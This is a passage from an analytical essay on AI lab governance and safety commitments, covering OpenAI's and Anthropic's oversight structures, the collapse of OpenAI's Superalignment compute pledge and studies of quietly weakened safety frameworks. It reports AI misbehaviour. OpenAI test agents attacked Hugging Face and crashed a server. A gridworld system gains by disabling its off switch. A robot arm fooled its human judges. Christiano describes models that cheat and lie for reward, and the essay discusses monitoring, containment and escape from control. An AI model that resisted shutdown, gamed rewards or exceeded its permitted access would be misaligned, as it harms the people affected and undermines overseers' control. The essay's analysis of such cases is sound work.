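OpenAI's committee has the more useful power for a dispute like this one, because it can stop one model without removing anyone. Anthropic's trustees are further from the business, but if their directors disagree with them, the trustees have to replace part of the board. A trustee might accept a lot of risk before doing that over a single model.

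### The case that guardians will do too little

Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, thinks OpenAI's settlement is stronger than the earlier proposals, under which the nonprofit would mainly have made grants. But most of the Foundation's directors also help run the company, and she told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Transformer's *What you need to know about the OpenAI restructure* said more bluntly that the Foundation's directors "largely defer to Altman".

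Not For Private Gain (2026) reviewed the first ten months and found no public evidence that the Foundation had any staff for overseeing the company. The Foundation had hired people to make grants but had not appointed a chief executive, and the safety committee consisted of part-time directors. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, testified in Musk's lawsuit that the nonprofit was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company was the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety". In July 2026 OpenAI added David Vélez and Robin Vince to both boards. Each runs a company that is a significant OpenAI customer.

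OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face that same month. On 27 June, OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to one of their tests, but advised that stopping the test "was not required". The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, and OpenAI resumed its cybersecurity tests three days later. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether anyone had told the safety committee about the earlier warnings. OpenAI has said the committee will oversee its investigation.

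The committee could not have prevented this attack by halting a release, because the agents did their damage during testing. It also oversees how OpenAI develops models, so it could have demanded safer tests, but only if it had known about the problem in time. OpenAI's board had the same difficulty learning about problems in time in 2023.

Kolter's testimony at Musk's trial is the best evidence on the other side. He said the committee had formally requested a delay to a model twice, had caused other delays by asking for more data before its final review, and had met no pushback. So the committee does use its power. It is harder to tell how much pressure the committee could withstand, because OpenAI has not said which models were delayed or for how long. Nobody would have much reason to resist a short delay to a minor product.

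A defender of the committee could add that it may influence decisions without refusing anything. If executives expect it to reject a risky model, they may fix the model before submitting it. But executives who saw the committee as a formality would also give it few reasons to intervene in public. To tell which is happening, outsiders would need to know what the committee asked for and what changed as a result. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose this in its first annual report on the mission.

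### The Ben & Jerry's argument

Fried and Reiter accept that guardians may do too little, but they think scholars have neglected the danger that guardians do too much. Investors cannot replace these guardians, and nobody can measure benefit to humanity well enough to reward them for it. The guardians might therefore do something that loses investors a great deal of money and also damages the mission. Fried and Reiter call this "double trouble", and their main example is an ice cream company.

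Unilever, a consumer-goods group, bought Ben & Jerry's in 2000. To win the deal, it agreed to leave the company's social mission and brand integrity to an independent board. Nine of the 11 directors chose their own successors, and Unilever could not remove them. Unilever appointed the chief executive and kept control of finance and operations.

For about twenty years the two sides settled their disputes in private. The board says it persuaded Unilever in 2008 not to close a factory in Vermont. In July 2021, the board decided over Unilever's objections that Ben & Jerry's should stop selling ice cream in the occupied Palestinian territories. The company announced that it would not renew its Israeli licensee's contract, which ran until the end of 2022. Israeli law did not allow the licensee to serve the rest of Israel and refuse customers in the territories, so in practice the decision threatened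 all sales in Israel.

Several US states sold their holdings in Unilever under laws against boycotting Israel. New York's pension fund alone held $111 million of its shares. The licensee sued, and an activist investor, Nelson Peltz, urged Unilever's chief executive to end the boycott and later joined Unilever's board. In June 2022 Unilever settled with the licensee by permanently transferring the rights he needed to sell Ben & Jerry's in Israel and the territories under its Hebrew and Arabic names. The Ben & Jerry's directors, who had tried to end those sales, sued Unilever twice. In 2025 Unilever moved its ice cream brands into a separate company.

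Fried and Reiter count OpenAI as the second case. Its directors nearly destroyed the investors' stakes when they dismissed Altman. He then came back, and researchers known for caution, including Sutskever and Murati, eventually left and founded competitors. Fried and Reiter admit that the directors may simply have disliked Altman. Anthropic was the third company with such guardians. When it filed its draft prospectus in June, Fortune (2026) wrote that one of the three had failed, one had melted down, and the third was going public.

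### How far the comparison holds

The history supports Fried and Reiter on the risk to investors, though probably less than they suggest. They cite a fall of almost $10 billion in Unilever's market value around the time of the boycott, but Unilever also released disappointing results that week, and investors were worried about the rising cost of its raw materials. (Fried has also served as an expert witness in an arbitration connected to one of the disputes in the paper, which he discloses.)

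The sample has only three companies because it excludes other firms that mission-minded bodies control. A charitable trust controls the chocolate maker Hershey, but it needs Hershey's profits to pay for a school, so it wants much the same thing as other shareholders. Novo Nordisk's foundation also relies on the company's dividends. Patagonia and Bosch have no outside investors to harm. These are sensible reasons to exclude those firms, but doing so leaves hardly any evidence about how often guardians like OpenAI's would fail.

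Another explanation for both failures is that the guardians had enough power to start a fight but too little to win it. Ben & Jerry's directors could announce a boycott, but Unilever still controlled the business and could give away the Israeli part of it. OpenAI's directors could dismiss Altman but could not make anyone stay and work for his replacement. Weaker guardians might have avoided both fights. Guardians with a narrower but more secure power, such as the power to halt one model, might also have avoided them, because they could have got their way without provoking the whole company.

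Ben & Jerry's directors also had no public official overseeing them, whereas OpenAI's guardians answer to two attorneys general, who can intervene if the guardians neglect the mission. This oversight does not protect investors, because the attorneys general represent the public's interest in the charity. Fried and Reiter doubt that the two offices will have the will, the means or the political strength to oversee the guardians well, as do people who expect the guardians to do too little.

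The two sides of this dispute agree more about the next few years than they appear to. Fried and Reiter don't expect OpenAI's present directors to repeat what the board did in 2023. The new directors know that engineers could take an abandoned project elsewhere, and they can spend more through the Foundation if the company does well. Fried and Reiter therefore think the directors may be tempted to put growth first, which Aprill also fears. The two expect the danger of reckless guardians to rise later, as the seats pass to people nobody has yet thought of, just as nobody at Unilever in 2000 foresaw a dispute about Israel.

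They also argue that guardians at one or two labs would do little for the public, because other companies would take up whatever the guarded labs gave up. This argument applies the competition account to boards, and it is most persuasive when rivals are close behind. Even a lone guardian could do some good by preventing an accident inside its own lab, such as the attack on Hugging Face, which competitors would not have wanted to repeat.

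### Anthropic's kill switch

Fried and Reiter prefer Anthropic's structure because investors could override it. They call the stockholders' power to amend the trust without the trustees' consent a "kill switch," because a supermajority could presumably use it to dismiss the trustees. Anthropic's lawyers called it a "failsafe" and said the required majority would grow as the technology became more powerful, but the company did not publish the figure.

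The switch is meant to work mainly as a threat. Trustees who know stockholders could dismiss them have a reason to avoid decisions that almost every stockholder would think absurd. Fried and Reiter doubt that investors would use the switch if humanity really were in danger, partly because they would fear public anger and government intervention.

This assumes that investors could recognise the danger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that delaying a safe model costs a lab $10 billion and that releasing a dangerous one does $1 trillion of damage. A guardian who weighs both should hold back any model with more than about a 1% chance of being dangerous. About 99 of every 100 models held back near that threshold would have been safe. The guardian would be right to delay all of them, but investors would see a long run of expensive false alarms and could conclude in good faith that the guardian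 was unreasonable. They would therefore be most likely to use the switch when a careful guardian is worth having.

The switch may not have survived the share offering. Fried and Reiter wrote in May 2026 that a listing would presumably dilute the founders' holdings and make it harder for them to block the switch's use. Anthropic then gave the founders a vote that new shares cannot dilute. Stokel-Walker reports that changing the structure now requires substantial agreement from several parties, which suggests that ordinary stockholders can no longer dismiss the trustees on their own.

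Whether a supermajority can be reached without Anthropic's founders depends on how the company counts it. If it uses the general shareholder vote, the founders are needed, because everyone else together has 49.9%. If it counts shares of the company's equity, outside investors and employees could meet a threshold of 75% or even 85% without them. The founders hold about 1.7 billion shares, roughly 9% of the company at the $1.5 trillion valuation that Reuters reported before the listing, in a story carried by The Standard.

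In the first case, the switch no longer protects investors from the trustees as Fried and Reiter describe. Investors seem to have accepted that possibility. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) had suggested that Anthropic's public-benefit duties could lead some of them to discount the stock, yet they bought $81 billion of it. They may trust the founders, who own many shares, to stop the trustees from doing anything ruinous. But the founders also run the company, and the trustees are there to overrule them if they put profit above the mission. If the founders can block a dismissal or help carry one out, the trustees have to worry about how the people they are supposed to check will react.

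OpenAI may soon have to settle similar questions. It is reportedly planning its own share offering in 2027 or sooner. In September, Not For Private Gain asked it to confirm that, after the offering, the Foundation would still control the board and the safety committee would keep its contractual rights.

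## What became of promises to do alignment research

Even if someone can stop a dangerous model, building a safe one takes alignment research. How much of it gets done depends on the people and computing power a lab gives it. All three labs said they would do this research. OpenAI went furthest by promising a specific share of its computing power in July 2023, but it closed the team responsible ten months later.

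### The early safety teams

DeepMind and OpenAI each had a small safety group by 2017. That year DeepMind's researchers published a set of simple grid games, each designed around one way an AI system can go wrong. In one, the system could do better by disabling its own off switch. In another, the shortest route to the goal required pushing a box into a corner, where it could never be moved again. Two of the better learning algorithms of the time did badly on the games.

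DeepMind made no public promise about how much alignment research it would do. OpenAI committed in its 2018 Charter to doing "the research required to make AGI safe", but did not say how much it would do.

The groups did their most influential work together. In 2017 researchers from both labs, including Paul Christiano, Dario Amodei and Shane Legg, showed how to train a system when nobody can write its goal down as a formula. A person watches two short clips of the system's behaviour and picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give clips scores that predict the person's choices, and the system then learns to behave in ways that raise its score. If clip A scores *a* and clip B scores *b*, the predicted chance that the person prefers A is eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ), so a one-point lead gives A about a 73% chance of being preferred.

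With about 900 such comparisons, a simulated robot learned to do a backflip. The researchers also described a failure in which a robot arm that was supposed to grasp an object instead learned to hover between the object and the camera, which fooled the person judging the clips into approving.

### How a safety method helped to sell chatbots

The method became known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, and its commercial value became obvious once OpenAI applied it to language models. GPT-3, released in 2020, continued whatever text it received, so a user who asked a question might get a list of further questions. OpenAI paid people to compare answers and trained new versions on their choices. In 2022 it reported that people preferred a model trained this way to the original GPT-3, even though the new model had 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and GPT-3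 had 175 billion.

ChatGPT followed that November. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes human feedback as a key technique that made ChatGPT possible. Christiano defended his work on human feedback in early 2023, arguing that developers would have found other ways to make chatbots useful, and that researchers had to get the simplest method working before they could study how it fails.

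OpenAI's own alignment leaders acknowledged in *Introducing Superalignment* (2023) that "our current alignment techniques will not scale to superintelligence". The method depends on people judging what an AI system does, and they will not be able to do that reliably for systems much smarter than themselves. By 2026 Christiano thought the problem had already begun. In his view, current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat and lie to get them, and penalising the cheating sometimes teaches them to cheat more cleverly.

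The labs are right that safety research and product work can overlap, and this is the best example. But customers pay for answers they like today and have little reason to pay for methods of supervising a system that does not exist yet, so a lab has to fund that research deliberately.

### The split of 2020 and 2021

Amodei, who ran research at OpenAI, left in December 2020, and the rest of Anthropic's founders left around the same time to start their safety-first company. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Amodei denied the popular explanations that they had left over Microsoft's investment or because they objected to selling AI. He pointed out that he had worked on commercialising GPT-3 himself. He said they left because it is unproductive to argue with somebody else's vision, and better to pursue your own with people you trust.

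That complaint is more about leadership than about how much alignment research OpenAI did. It is also a founder's account of his own departure, given after his new company had become OpenAI's rival.

Christiano also left in early 2021 and set up the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. OpenAI rebuilt its team under Jan Leike, a hire from DeepMind who had worked on the 2017 experiment.

Anthropic set out its approach to alignment research in 2023 in *Core views*, which also explained why it needed large models. The company did not know how hard alignment would be, so it planned for several possibilities. If alignment was easy, existing methods might nearly be enough, and misuse of AI would be the bigger worry. If it was hard, the company would look for better methods. If it was close to impossible, Anthropic would collect the evidence and warn others. It therefore spread its research across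 several fields, including interpretability (working out what happens inside a model) and tests for dangerous behaviour such as deception.

Anthropic's plan is sensible for people who do not know the answer, but it contains no budget or date, so nobody could later show that the company had failed to keep to it.

### The Superalignment pledge

On 5 July 2023, OpenAI announced its Superalignment team, led by Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, which aimed to solve "the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment" in four years. OpenAI said that success was not guaranteed.

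The team planned to build an automated alignment researcher about as capable as a human one, then use large amounts of computing power to have it do the rest of the work. To trust such a system, the team would need to train it on tasks that people find hard to judge, using other AI systems to help with the judging. The team would then search the trained model for bad behaviour and signs of trouble in its internal workings. Finally, it would deliberately train some misaligned models to test whether its checks caught them.

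In July 2023, OpenAI promised this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". The words "to date" limited the promise to a share of the compute secured by then, and OpenAI's computing power was growing fast. Many people still took it to mean a fifth of everything OpenAI had, and Lawfare later described it as 20% of the company's computing resources.

The team also didn't know how to count the 20%. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) reports, citing one source, that nobody ever explained whether the team would get 20% in each of the four years, 5% a year, or 1 or 2% at first and most of it at the end. Suppose, with invented numbers, that OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in 2023 and that its total tripled every year.

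| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | All four years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's total, in units | 100 | 300 | 900 | 2,700 | 4,000 |
| Team gets 20 units a year | 20% | 6.7% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 2% |
| Team gets 5 units a year | 5% | 1.7% | 0.6% | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Team gets 1 unit a year, then 17 | 1% | 0.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 0.5% |

A fifth of all the computing power OpenAI had over the four years would be 800 units. The pledge amounts to 80 units on the most generous of these readings and 20 on the others. Twenty units could still have been far more than any outside safety group had, so the pledge wasn't empty. But on the last reading, OpenAI could have given the team almost nothing until the summer of 2026 without breaking it.

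### What the team received

Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. OpenAI then told the remaining staff, about 25 people, that it was disbanding the team and moving them to other jobs.

Six people familiar with the team told Kahn that it never received close to 20% of the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. It got a much smaller amount through the ordinary budget, which OpenAI reviewed every quarter. The team could ask for more chips between reviews, but executives routinely refused. Leike made similar complaints under his own name, writing that his team had been "sailing against the wind" and sometimes "struggling for compute", while safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products".

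The six were anonymous, which would normally weaken their evidence, but they had an obvious reason. Under OpenAI's exit agreements at the time, departing staff could lose their equity if they criticised the company. Altman said he had not known about the clause, called it embarrassing and promised to fix it. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions.

The sources disagreed about when the team's compute shortage started. Five said it got worse after the attempt to remove Altman in November 2023, when Sutskever stopped working at the office and the team lost the one person with enough standing to argue for its share. Another said the shortage had existed from the beginning. The five sources' version fits the drift account, in which OpenAI made a real commitment but let it lapse after its defender lost a power struggle. If the sixth is right, OpenAI promised compute that it never arranged to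 provide, and the sceptics have the better explanation.

Either version counts against the labs' claim that safety researchers need to be inside a frontier company. The Superalignment team was inside one, with a co-founder in charge, and still could not get the chips it had been publicly promised.

The team did produce research. In a December 2023 paper, it tested whether a weak supervisor can bring out the abilities of a stronger model, as people would have to do with superintelligence. The researchers trained GPT-4 on examples labeled by a far less capable model, at the level of GPT-2 from 2019. The labels contained many mistakes, but on language tasks the trained GPT-4 did much better than its supervisor and came close to its predecessor, GPT-3.5. This was encouraging, though the gap between two existing models may be easier to bridge than the gap between people and a superintelligence.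 According to one of Kahn's sources, a lack of computing power held back the team's more ambitious ideas.

### OpenAI's reply

In a reply that Kahn quotes, Altman and Greg Brockman thanked Leike and wrote that OpenAI had to keep improving its safety work as each new model raised the stakes. They described doing more testing of models under development and less theoretical work on future ones. This choice is defensible, but it differs from the programme OpenAI had announced.

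That August, after US senators asked whether OpenAI would honour the pledge, Altman wrote that the company was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts "across the entire company", as it had said the previous July. The 2023 promise was narrower, covering superintelligence alignment. OpenAI did expect many teams to contribute, so the computing power need not all have gone to Leike's group. But it had also described the new work as an addition to its efforts to make products like ChatGPT safer. Under Altman's wording, those efforts could count towards the 20%, so OpenAI might need to change very little if it already used a lot of computing power on them.

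### Closed teams and continuing work

OpenAI has closed several more teams with safety in their name or their job description.

| Team | Its job | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | Research on aligning superintelligence | Closed in May 2024 |
| AGI Readiness | Advice on how prepared OpenAI and the world were for AGI | Closed in October 2024, when its leader, Miles Brundage, resigned |
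| Mission Alignment | Promoting OpenAI's mission | Closed in early 2026 |
| Preparedness | Assessing catastrophic risks from models | Closed in July 2026 |

Of the four teams, only Superalignment existed mainly to do alignment research, though people often read what happened to them as a series of cuts to that research. The Next Web's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again*, for example, calls Mission Alignment the successor to Superalignment, but the two teams had different jobs despite their similar names. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that OpenAI created the seven-person Mission Alignment team to promote the company's mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone.

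OpenAI continued to test its models for risks, and acted on the results, after it reportedly disbanded its Preparedness team. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process*, citing the Financial Times, says the team's duties were divided among senior staff in other teams. On 7 August, within about a week, an unreleased model called Astra performed so strongly in internal tests that OpenAI could not rule out its highest category of cyber risk. *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026) reports that these results and the attack on Hugging Face led OpenAI to stop one kind of training on its newest models for two weeks and to put its largest planned training run on hold.

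The same month, though, Axios' *OpenAI sheds senior execs in pre-IPO refresh* (2026) cited a Wired report that the teams responsible for aligning OpenAI's most powerful models were in the middle of a messy reorganisation. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, had left in July as OpenAI put its safety teams under Mia Glaese, a vice-president for research and safety. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that this would give safety work "an earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models and launches. Critics replied that a safety team inside the research division is less independent and has less power to delay a product. The Free Press Journal's *Who Is Chloe Bakalar?* (2026) found no stated disagreement over safety behind Heidecke's exit.

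Commentators had the same argument in 2024, when OpenAI closed its Superalignment team and said it was moving the researchers into its wider research division. In *Why OpenAI's Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*, Holmes said the move could help but acknowledged that critics had good reason for doubt. A Lawfare article said the best explanation for the closure was that OpenAI no longer took catastrophic risk seriously.

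Chen and Holmes's argument is reasonable for research that improves the next model, because the people building that model have to use the research. It works less well for superintelligence, where a researcher whose project will not matter for years must compete for chips with colleagues who have a launch date. One way to protect such a project is to give it a separate team with its own budget. The Superalignment team was separate but lacked the budget, so its closure is weaker evidence of OpenAI's priorities than the rejected requests are.

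### What outsiders can count

Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, estimated that the number of people working on AGI safety at the company had fallen from about 30 to about 16 by that August, Fortune (2024) reported. A fall of nearly half is hard to explain by reorganisation. These figures are one former employee's estimates, however, and depend on whom he counted.

Some of those who left continued alignment research elsewhere. Leike joined Anthropic within two weeks to work on similar problems. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder, followed in August, saying that he wanted to concentrate on alignment and that a lack of support for it at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. The field lost fewer researchers than OpenAI did, but OpenAI still had its own models to align and fewer experienced researchers to do it.

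By contrast, DeepMind's AGI safety and alignment team wrote in August 2024 that it had grown by 39% in 2023 and by 37% so far in 2024, which means it nearly doubled in under two years. Without comparable figures for the rest of the company, we can't tell whether the team's share of DeepMind's staff rose or fell.

The spending figures are also hard to compare. Anthropic's figure of 6% of research compute covers one week and uses Anthropic's own definition of safety. OpenAI says its new monitoring adds about 20% to the compute used by the work it covers. This figure is unrelated to OpenAI's old pledge, despite the resemblance. If monitoring covered half of OpenAI's computing, it would add 10% to the total, all of it used to watch models rather than to learn how to align them.

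Publications are a poor measure of whether a lab kept its promise to do alignment research, partly because they appear late. In June 2024, three weeks after the Superalignment team closed, OpenAI published a study of the concepts inside GPT-4, co-written by Leike and Sutskever. Counting papers would have made that month look productive. A lab can also do useful alignment research and keep it secret, or publish a great deal about problems that matter little.

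A lab could settle much of this by publishing annual figures for the staff and computing power it gives to work on future systems, counted separately from product safety and using a consistent definition, but none of the three does.

### The plans and the problem in late 2026

OpenAI now plans on the assumption that alignment may fail. In November, it wrote in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", and that during training it depends more on containing and monitoring its models. It has also started to require safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for its next stage of use.

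Google DeepMind had set out a similar approach in April 2025. Its researchers proposed training models well, with AI helping people judge the models' work, and also restricting and monitoring the models in case the training failed. Anthropic trains Claude on a written account of how it should behave, including a rule against resisting shutdown. But according to Rosenbacke and colleagues, Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing, said in September that the company does not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

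Altman agrees that the problem is open, saying "We have not solved alignment" in an interview quoted in Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. He added that he believed no other lab had solved it either. He called a 10% chance of human extinction by the end of the decade unacceptable and said OpenAI had never taken such a risk. Hubinger's estimate covers a longer period, so both could be right, but neither number is based on anything like a measurement.

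On 30 November Altman and Brockman went further, arguing that even a fully aligned system could escape human control if its abilities went far beyond what people can understand, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). On that view, the company could still have had reason to limit its models even if the Superalignment team had met its goal.

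The team's deadline is July 2027. Its plan to hand alignment research over to AI looks much more practical than it did in 2023, because AI systems now do a lot of research. But the plan also faces the problem Christiano describes. If training rewards a model for research that people rate highly, the model may learn to produce work that only looks convincing, much as the robot arm learned to hover in front of the camera.

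## How written safety commitments have been revised and kept

None of the three labs publishes consistent figures on its alignment research, but all of them publish safety frameworks. Anyone who has kept an old version can compare it with the new one to see whether the promises got weaker, and can check the lab's announcement to see whether it told readers. It is much harder to find out whether the lab then behaved differently.

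### Tracing 710 commitments

*Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) compares successive versions of AI developers' safety frameworks across the industry. Zhu, a researcher at the Oxford Internet Institute, collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks. Only seven developers had released more than one numbered version, so the results cover those seven: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, xAI and the South Korean company Naver. Zhu traced 710 commitments across twelve pairs of consecutive versions, including new commitments that appear only in the later version of a pair.

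A commitment here is any statement in which a company binds itself to a practice, whether the verb is "must" or only "may". A change to it is material if it alters what the commitment covers, what triggers it, who has to act, how strongly it binds (as when "will" becomes "may"), what the company will disclose, or what must happen after a given test result. Rewording a sentence without changing its force is not material. Zhu recorded a commitment as weakened if it became stronger in one respect and weaker in another.

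Zhu then read the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post, and asked what a person who read nothing else would learn. A change is announced if that person would know that the commitment had changed and in which direction. It is partly announced if the account names the commitment, or the group it belongs to, but not what happened to it. Otherwise it is silent. Zhu calculates two rates from these counts:

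- strict rate = (silent + partly announced) ÷ all material changes
- lenient rate = silent ÷ all material changes

### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic dropped its pause commitment in its February 2026 revision, from version 2.2 to 3.0. Of the 69 commitments Zhu traced from the old version, Anthropic kept nine without material change and strengthened four. It weakened or removed the other 56, or moved them into another document or a list of recommendations. It also added 26 commitments, for a total of 86 material changes.

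Of the 86, Anthropic announced 28, partly announced 31 and did not announce 27. The unannounced share is 67% (58/86) under the strict count, which includes those partly announced, and 31% (27/86) under the lenient count, which leaves them out.

Zhu counts the end of the pause among the 28 announced changes because Anthropic explained it at length. Zhu's use of "announced" is sometimes generous, however. It also covers the removal of a promise to delete model weights in some circumstances, because Anthropic had written that it was loosening its unilateral commitments as a group, though its post did not mention deleting weights.

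Anthropic announced some changes only partly, including one to when it has to test a model fully. Under version 2.2, one trigger for a new assessment was a fourfold rise in "effective compute", a measure that combines computing power with better training methods. Anthropic announced how often it would publish its new Risk Reports, but not that it had dropped this trigger.

Anthropic's unannounced changes include dropping its promise to keep a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. The company had also promised detailed security audits, with tests by outside experts. A vaguer version of that promise remains in a separate compliance document, but Anthropic's account of version 3.0 does not direct readers to it.

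Anthropic's account of this revision is more than 14,000 words long, by far the longest in the study, but contains only three separate items. Most of it explains why the policy changed, which did not help a reader who wanted to know what changed. OpenAI's account of its 2025 revision contains twelve items in under 2,000 words, and its strict rate was lower, at 57%.

A redline, a marked-up copy that shows every edit, would have solved most of this. Anthropic has published one for five of its eight revisions, more than any other developer, but not for this one, which was the largest. Zhu checked the next, much smaller revision and found that the redline marked all five material changes, while the changelog and version history omitted two or described them only vaguely. Even with a redline, readers have to work out for themselves which edits matter. Zhu wants developers to be required to list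 each material change and its direction, which neither California's law nor the EU's code of practice requires.

### Results across the industry

xAI published no account of any of its revisions, so the silence rates cover the other eight pairs.

| Revision | Material changes | Announced | Partly announced | Silent | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 35 | 32 | 12 | 56% | 15% |
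| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 28 | 31 | 27 | 67% | 31% |
| OpenAI, beta to 2 | 42 | 18 | 14 | 10 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 8 | 11 | 13 | 75% | 41% |
| Google DeepMind, 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 14 | 10 | 3 | 48% | 11% |
| Meta, 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 27 | 20 | 34 | 67% | 42% |
| Microsoft, 1 to February 2026 | 21 | 3 | 5 | 13 | 86% | 62% |
| Naver, 2024 to 2.0 | 24 | 7 | 11 | 6 | 71% | 25% |
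| All eight | 392 | 140 | 134 | 118 | 64% | 30% |

Anthropic tells readers about as much as the average company does, so a lack of disclosure relative to other companies does not explain the criticism of version 3.0.

Across all twelve pairs, including xAI's, the companies made 306 material changes to existing commitments. In 230 of these changes (75%), they weakened, removed or relocated the commitment. The companies also added 173 new commitments, and including these as material changes lowers the share to about 48%. The counts don't show whether the public gained or lost overall, because Zhu gives every change the same weight, whether it involves a promise to stop training or a promise to hold a meeting.

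Companies also described weakenings more vaguely than strengthenings, though they hinted at both about equally often. On the strict measure, 70% of weakenings were silent, compared with 52% of strengthenings, and the share was higher for weakenings in seven of the eight pairs. On the lenient measure, the shares were nearly equal, at 33% and 30%.

Google DeepMind's framework has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research. In version 2.0, the threshold was progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates". In version 3.0, DeepMind replaced the number and the dates with "historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Microsoft extended the time between reviews of its framework from six months to twelve and called this "adjusting the update cadence". Meta wrote more bluntly in its changelog that its response to a high-risk model had changed from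 "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations".

Zhu also found that Anthropic had dropped part of its pause commitment well before the public argument about it. In version 2.0, Anthropic replaced its general promise to pause with one to "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed ASL-3 safeguards that were not ready. Anthropic did not mention this change in the changelog. Until version 3.0, it kept a narrower promise to pause training if its security fell short.

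### How far to trust the numbers

The study's main weakness is that no human coded the documents independently of Zhu. A Claude model made the first pass, Zhu corrected it, and other runs of Claude models then checked the results. Zhu also wrote the coding rules, had a hypothesis about the outcome and settled the disputed cases. A smaller concern is that Anthropic makes the models that helped judge its own disclosures, though Anthropic's results are not unusually favorable.

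The models agreed closely with Zhu on which changes were material and which way they went, but much less on whether a company had announced the changes. On a sample of 50 commitments, two models not used in the earlier coding scored 0.59 and 0.60 for agreement with Zhu, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Both scores fall below 0.667, the usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion. Most of the disagreements were over whether a change was announced or only partly announced.

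The strict rate is more robust than the lenient rate. Zhu re-examined the 249 commitments on which the repeat runs had disagreed with the earlier codes, then had them coded again. The strict rate fell only from 67% to 64%, while the lenient rate fell from 53% to 30%. It is fairly safe to conclude that readers could not fully identify most changes from the company's account, but any estimate of how many changes companies left out altogether is less reliable.

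The rates also depend on how finely one divides the text, dropping to 49% and 20% when counted by section instead of by commitment. Zhu has no comparison group, so it is unclear whether 64% is high for documents of this kind.

### How much the frameworks promise

The commitments appear to have been weak already, which limits how much further they could weaken. In 2025 Stelling and colleagues scored the same twelve developers' frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, in what Zhu calls the most thorough assessment to date. They adapted the criteria from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them under finding risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the process. The median score was 18%, with Anthropic highest at 34% and the Canadian company Cohere lowest at 8%.

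Low scores are not surprising in a field this young, and aviation had decades to develop its methods. But the researchers also calculated that a company would score 54%, three times the median, if it adopted the best practice among the twelve companies on each criterion. At least one developer had already put each element of that score in writing, so a company could object that no rival had promised all of them at once, but not that nobody else would promise a particular one.

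The researchers scored the frameworks as they stood at one point in time, before Anthropic's version 3.0. A later scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), covers evidence up to 3 June 2026. Seven outside reviewers graded nine companies on 37 indicators. Anthropic had the highest overall average, 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01. For safety frameworks alone, Anthropic received a B-, OpenAI a C+, Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-.

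The reviewers found that all four companies had weakened or abandoned pledges to pause, and one wrote that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Even after that retreat, Anthropic's framework received the highest grade, because the others were less detailed.

The reviewers chose their own weights for the indicators, and the institute had to assume that companies' official reports were true. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk, and that several reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, the French company that came last, told Axios that the method penalises developers who release their models openly. These are good reasons to be careful with the grades, but they matter less for the finding on pauses, because anyone can check it against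 the published texts, some of which Zhu quotes.

### The White House commitments of 2023

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored 16 companies on the eight voluntary commitments they had made to the US government, which range from safety testing to research on social risks. The team split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the government's own wording. Two team members scored the companies independently, agreed on 76% of the 480 scores, and settled the rest with their colleagues. A company got a point only if something it had published itself by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what the indicator required.

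OpenAI met the most indicators, 25 of 30 (83%). Anthropic met 80%, Google 77% and Microsoft 73%. Apple, which had joined a year after the first companies, met only four (13%). The average was 53%. The six companies in the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, had the six highest scores.

The companies did worst on protecting their model weights, with 11 of the 16 scoring zero. Wang and colleagues report the average as both 17% and 22.9%, but their scores for individual companies fit the lower figure. The next weakest area was paying outsiders to find and report flaws, at 34%. This is more surprising because a company may have good reason to keep its security measures quiet, but outsiders have to know about a reward to respond to it.

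The highest average score was 92%, for marking AI-generated sound and images, but half of the companies made no such products and mostly got their points automatically. The eight that made them averaged 84%.

The method can understate or overstate what a company did. A company got a zero if the researchers found no public evidence that it had acted, but most of the commitments did not require companies to publish anything. A company could also get a point for one constructive step even if it was doing something contradictory elsewhere. Meta, for example, got credit for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of some abuse.

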